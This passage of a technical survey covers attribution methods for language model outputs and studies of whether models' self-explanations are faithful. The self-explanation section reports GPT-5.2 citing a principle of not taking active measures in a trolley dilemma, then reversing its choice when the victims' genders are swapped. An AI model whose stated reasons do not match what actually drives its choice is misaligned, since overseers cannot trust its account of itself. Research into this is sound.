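Other researchers have kept the leave-one-out score and looked for faster ways to compute it. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores large sections before small ones and uses a smaller model to select which sources to score with the large model. This saves time but loses some accuracy. The smaller model may also rely on different sources than the large one, and Raiyan and colleagues' results with o3-mini showed how poorly one model's scores can fit another.

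Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. To estimate every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, their method needs a number of runs proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 times an unknown constant, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. The method fades tokens out gradually rather than deleting them, and measures how the output responds to random mixtures of small changes. The proof requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that complicated interactions between many tokens contribute very little. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

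The method computes gradients and changes the attention scores inside the network, so it can't explain a black-box model. Its estimates, like those of leave-one-out, also miss the importance of repeated information.

### Shortening a prompt

Input reduction needs a rule for deciding whether the model's answer has changed. The rule can require identical wording, the same final answer, or a probability above some threshold, and each choice may leave different text. If the model can produce the answer from its training alone, all three rules may allow the procedure to delete the entire context.

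Cohen-Wang and colleagues shortened contexts for a different purpose, to improve the model's answers. They ranked the sentences with ContextCite, kept only the top ones and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again. On two question-answering datasets, the new answers were more accurate on average than those based on the full context. Some answers must therefore have changed, so the remaining sentences were not always a sufficient subset for the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had often identified the right sentences the first time but misinterpreted them because of irrelevant text around them.

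The surviving text is far more readable than "did" because it consists of complete sentences, but it can still lack essential context. In one example, a larger Llama model answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Of the three highest-scoring sentences, two began with "It was released" and "He has also worked with", and only the third named Wilson and the album. For this dataset, the researchers kept every document that contained a high-scoring sentence to give the model more complete context.

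Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so deleting words from the input can change the reasoning, the answer or both. Suppose a model reads a letter dated 2024 and has to work out Maria's age. It writes "2024 − 1990 = 34" and then answers "34" with a probability of 0.99. The table shows invented results for three deletions.

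| Deleted from the prompt | New reasoning | Probability of "34" after the old reasoning | Probability of "34" after the new reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria was born in 1990." | "The letter gives no birth year." | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| "It is now 2024." | "The letter is from 2024, so 2024 − 1990 = 34." | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| "Answer in figures." | "2024 − 1990 = 34" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the investigator keeps the old reasoning in place, the sentence about Maria's birth gets a score of zero, because the model can copy the answer from its own calculation. ContextCite has this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite explains the second statement, the first is still there, so it may find no source for the second.

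If the model writes new reasoning instead, the birth sentence and the instruction "Answer in figures" both get high scores. The scores don't show that deleting the birth sentence changed the answer through the reasoning and that deleting the instruction changed it some other way. They also miss the second deletion, which changed the reasoning but not the answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of every earlier token on each token the model generates. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results. If the birth sentence has an influence of 0.8 on "1990" in the reasoning, and "1990" has an influence of 0.9 on the answer, that path contributes 0.72. This would give the birth sentence a high score even though its direct influence is zero. The result depends on the accuracy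 of the individual scores, and adding up paths can give a wrong total when either of two steps would have been enough to produce the answer.

Generating new reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because many models choose their words partly at random and may answer differently each time. If deleting a sentence lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 70%, it takes about 150 runs with the sentence and 150 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing 100 sentences this way takes about 15,000 runs, each with its own reasoning.

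### The model's own explanation

A much cheaper alternative is to ask the model why it gave its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such self-explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model first made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Another model then predicted the first model's decision about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

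(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the result is 0.30. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. It used five models as observers and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details, such as age or cholesterol.

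Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Self-explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

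These results come from short descriptions based on tables, where every case has the same features. Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped students predict a model's output on such data but not on film reviews, so self-explanations may also be less useful for ordinary text. Mayne and colleagues compared self-explanations with explanations from other models, so their study doesn't show whether LIME's scores would have helped the observers more.

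Their measure is based only on behaviour, so it also can't show whether an explanation gives the two checks of a program like FUNNY-FIRST in the right order.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. Mayne and colleagues' comparison is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because the self-explanations contained useful information that other models could not supply.

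Herrewijnen and colleagues' main target is the practice of testing self-explanations by deleting the words they mention. They give three reasons why such tests may not suit language models:

- The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run before and one after a deletion prove little.
- Models can react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the deleted word's meaning.
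- Models can answer from what they already know, or guess the sentiment of a review after all the words that express it are gone.

The first two problems mean that the tests need more computation, but they don't make them useless. Researchers can repeat each run and compare the effect of a deletion with that of an irrelevant edit. The third problem is harder to deal with. If a model's explanation cites "dreadful" but the model gives the same answer without that word, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count as evidence against the explanation. But the model may have used "dreadful" when it was present and other evidence when it was missing, as FUNNY-FIRST does with "moving". All three objections also apply to LIME and input reduction, because both depend on the same kind of deletion.

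The paper deliberately excludes prediction tests like the one by Mayne and colleagues, so it doesn't refute them. It recommends judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, but also says that acting on an unfaithful one is never safe.
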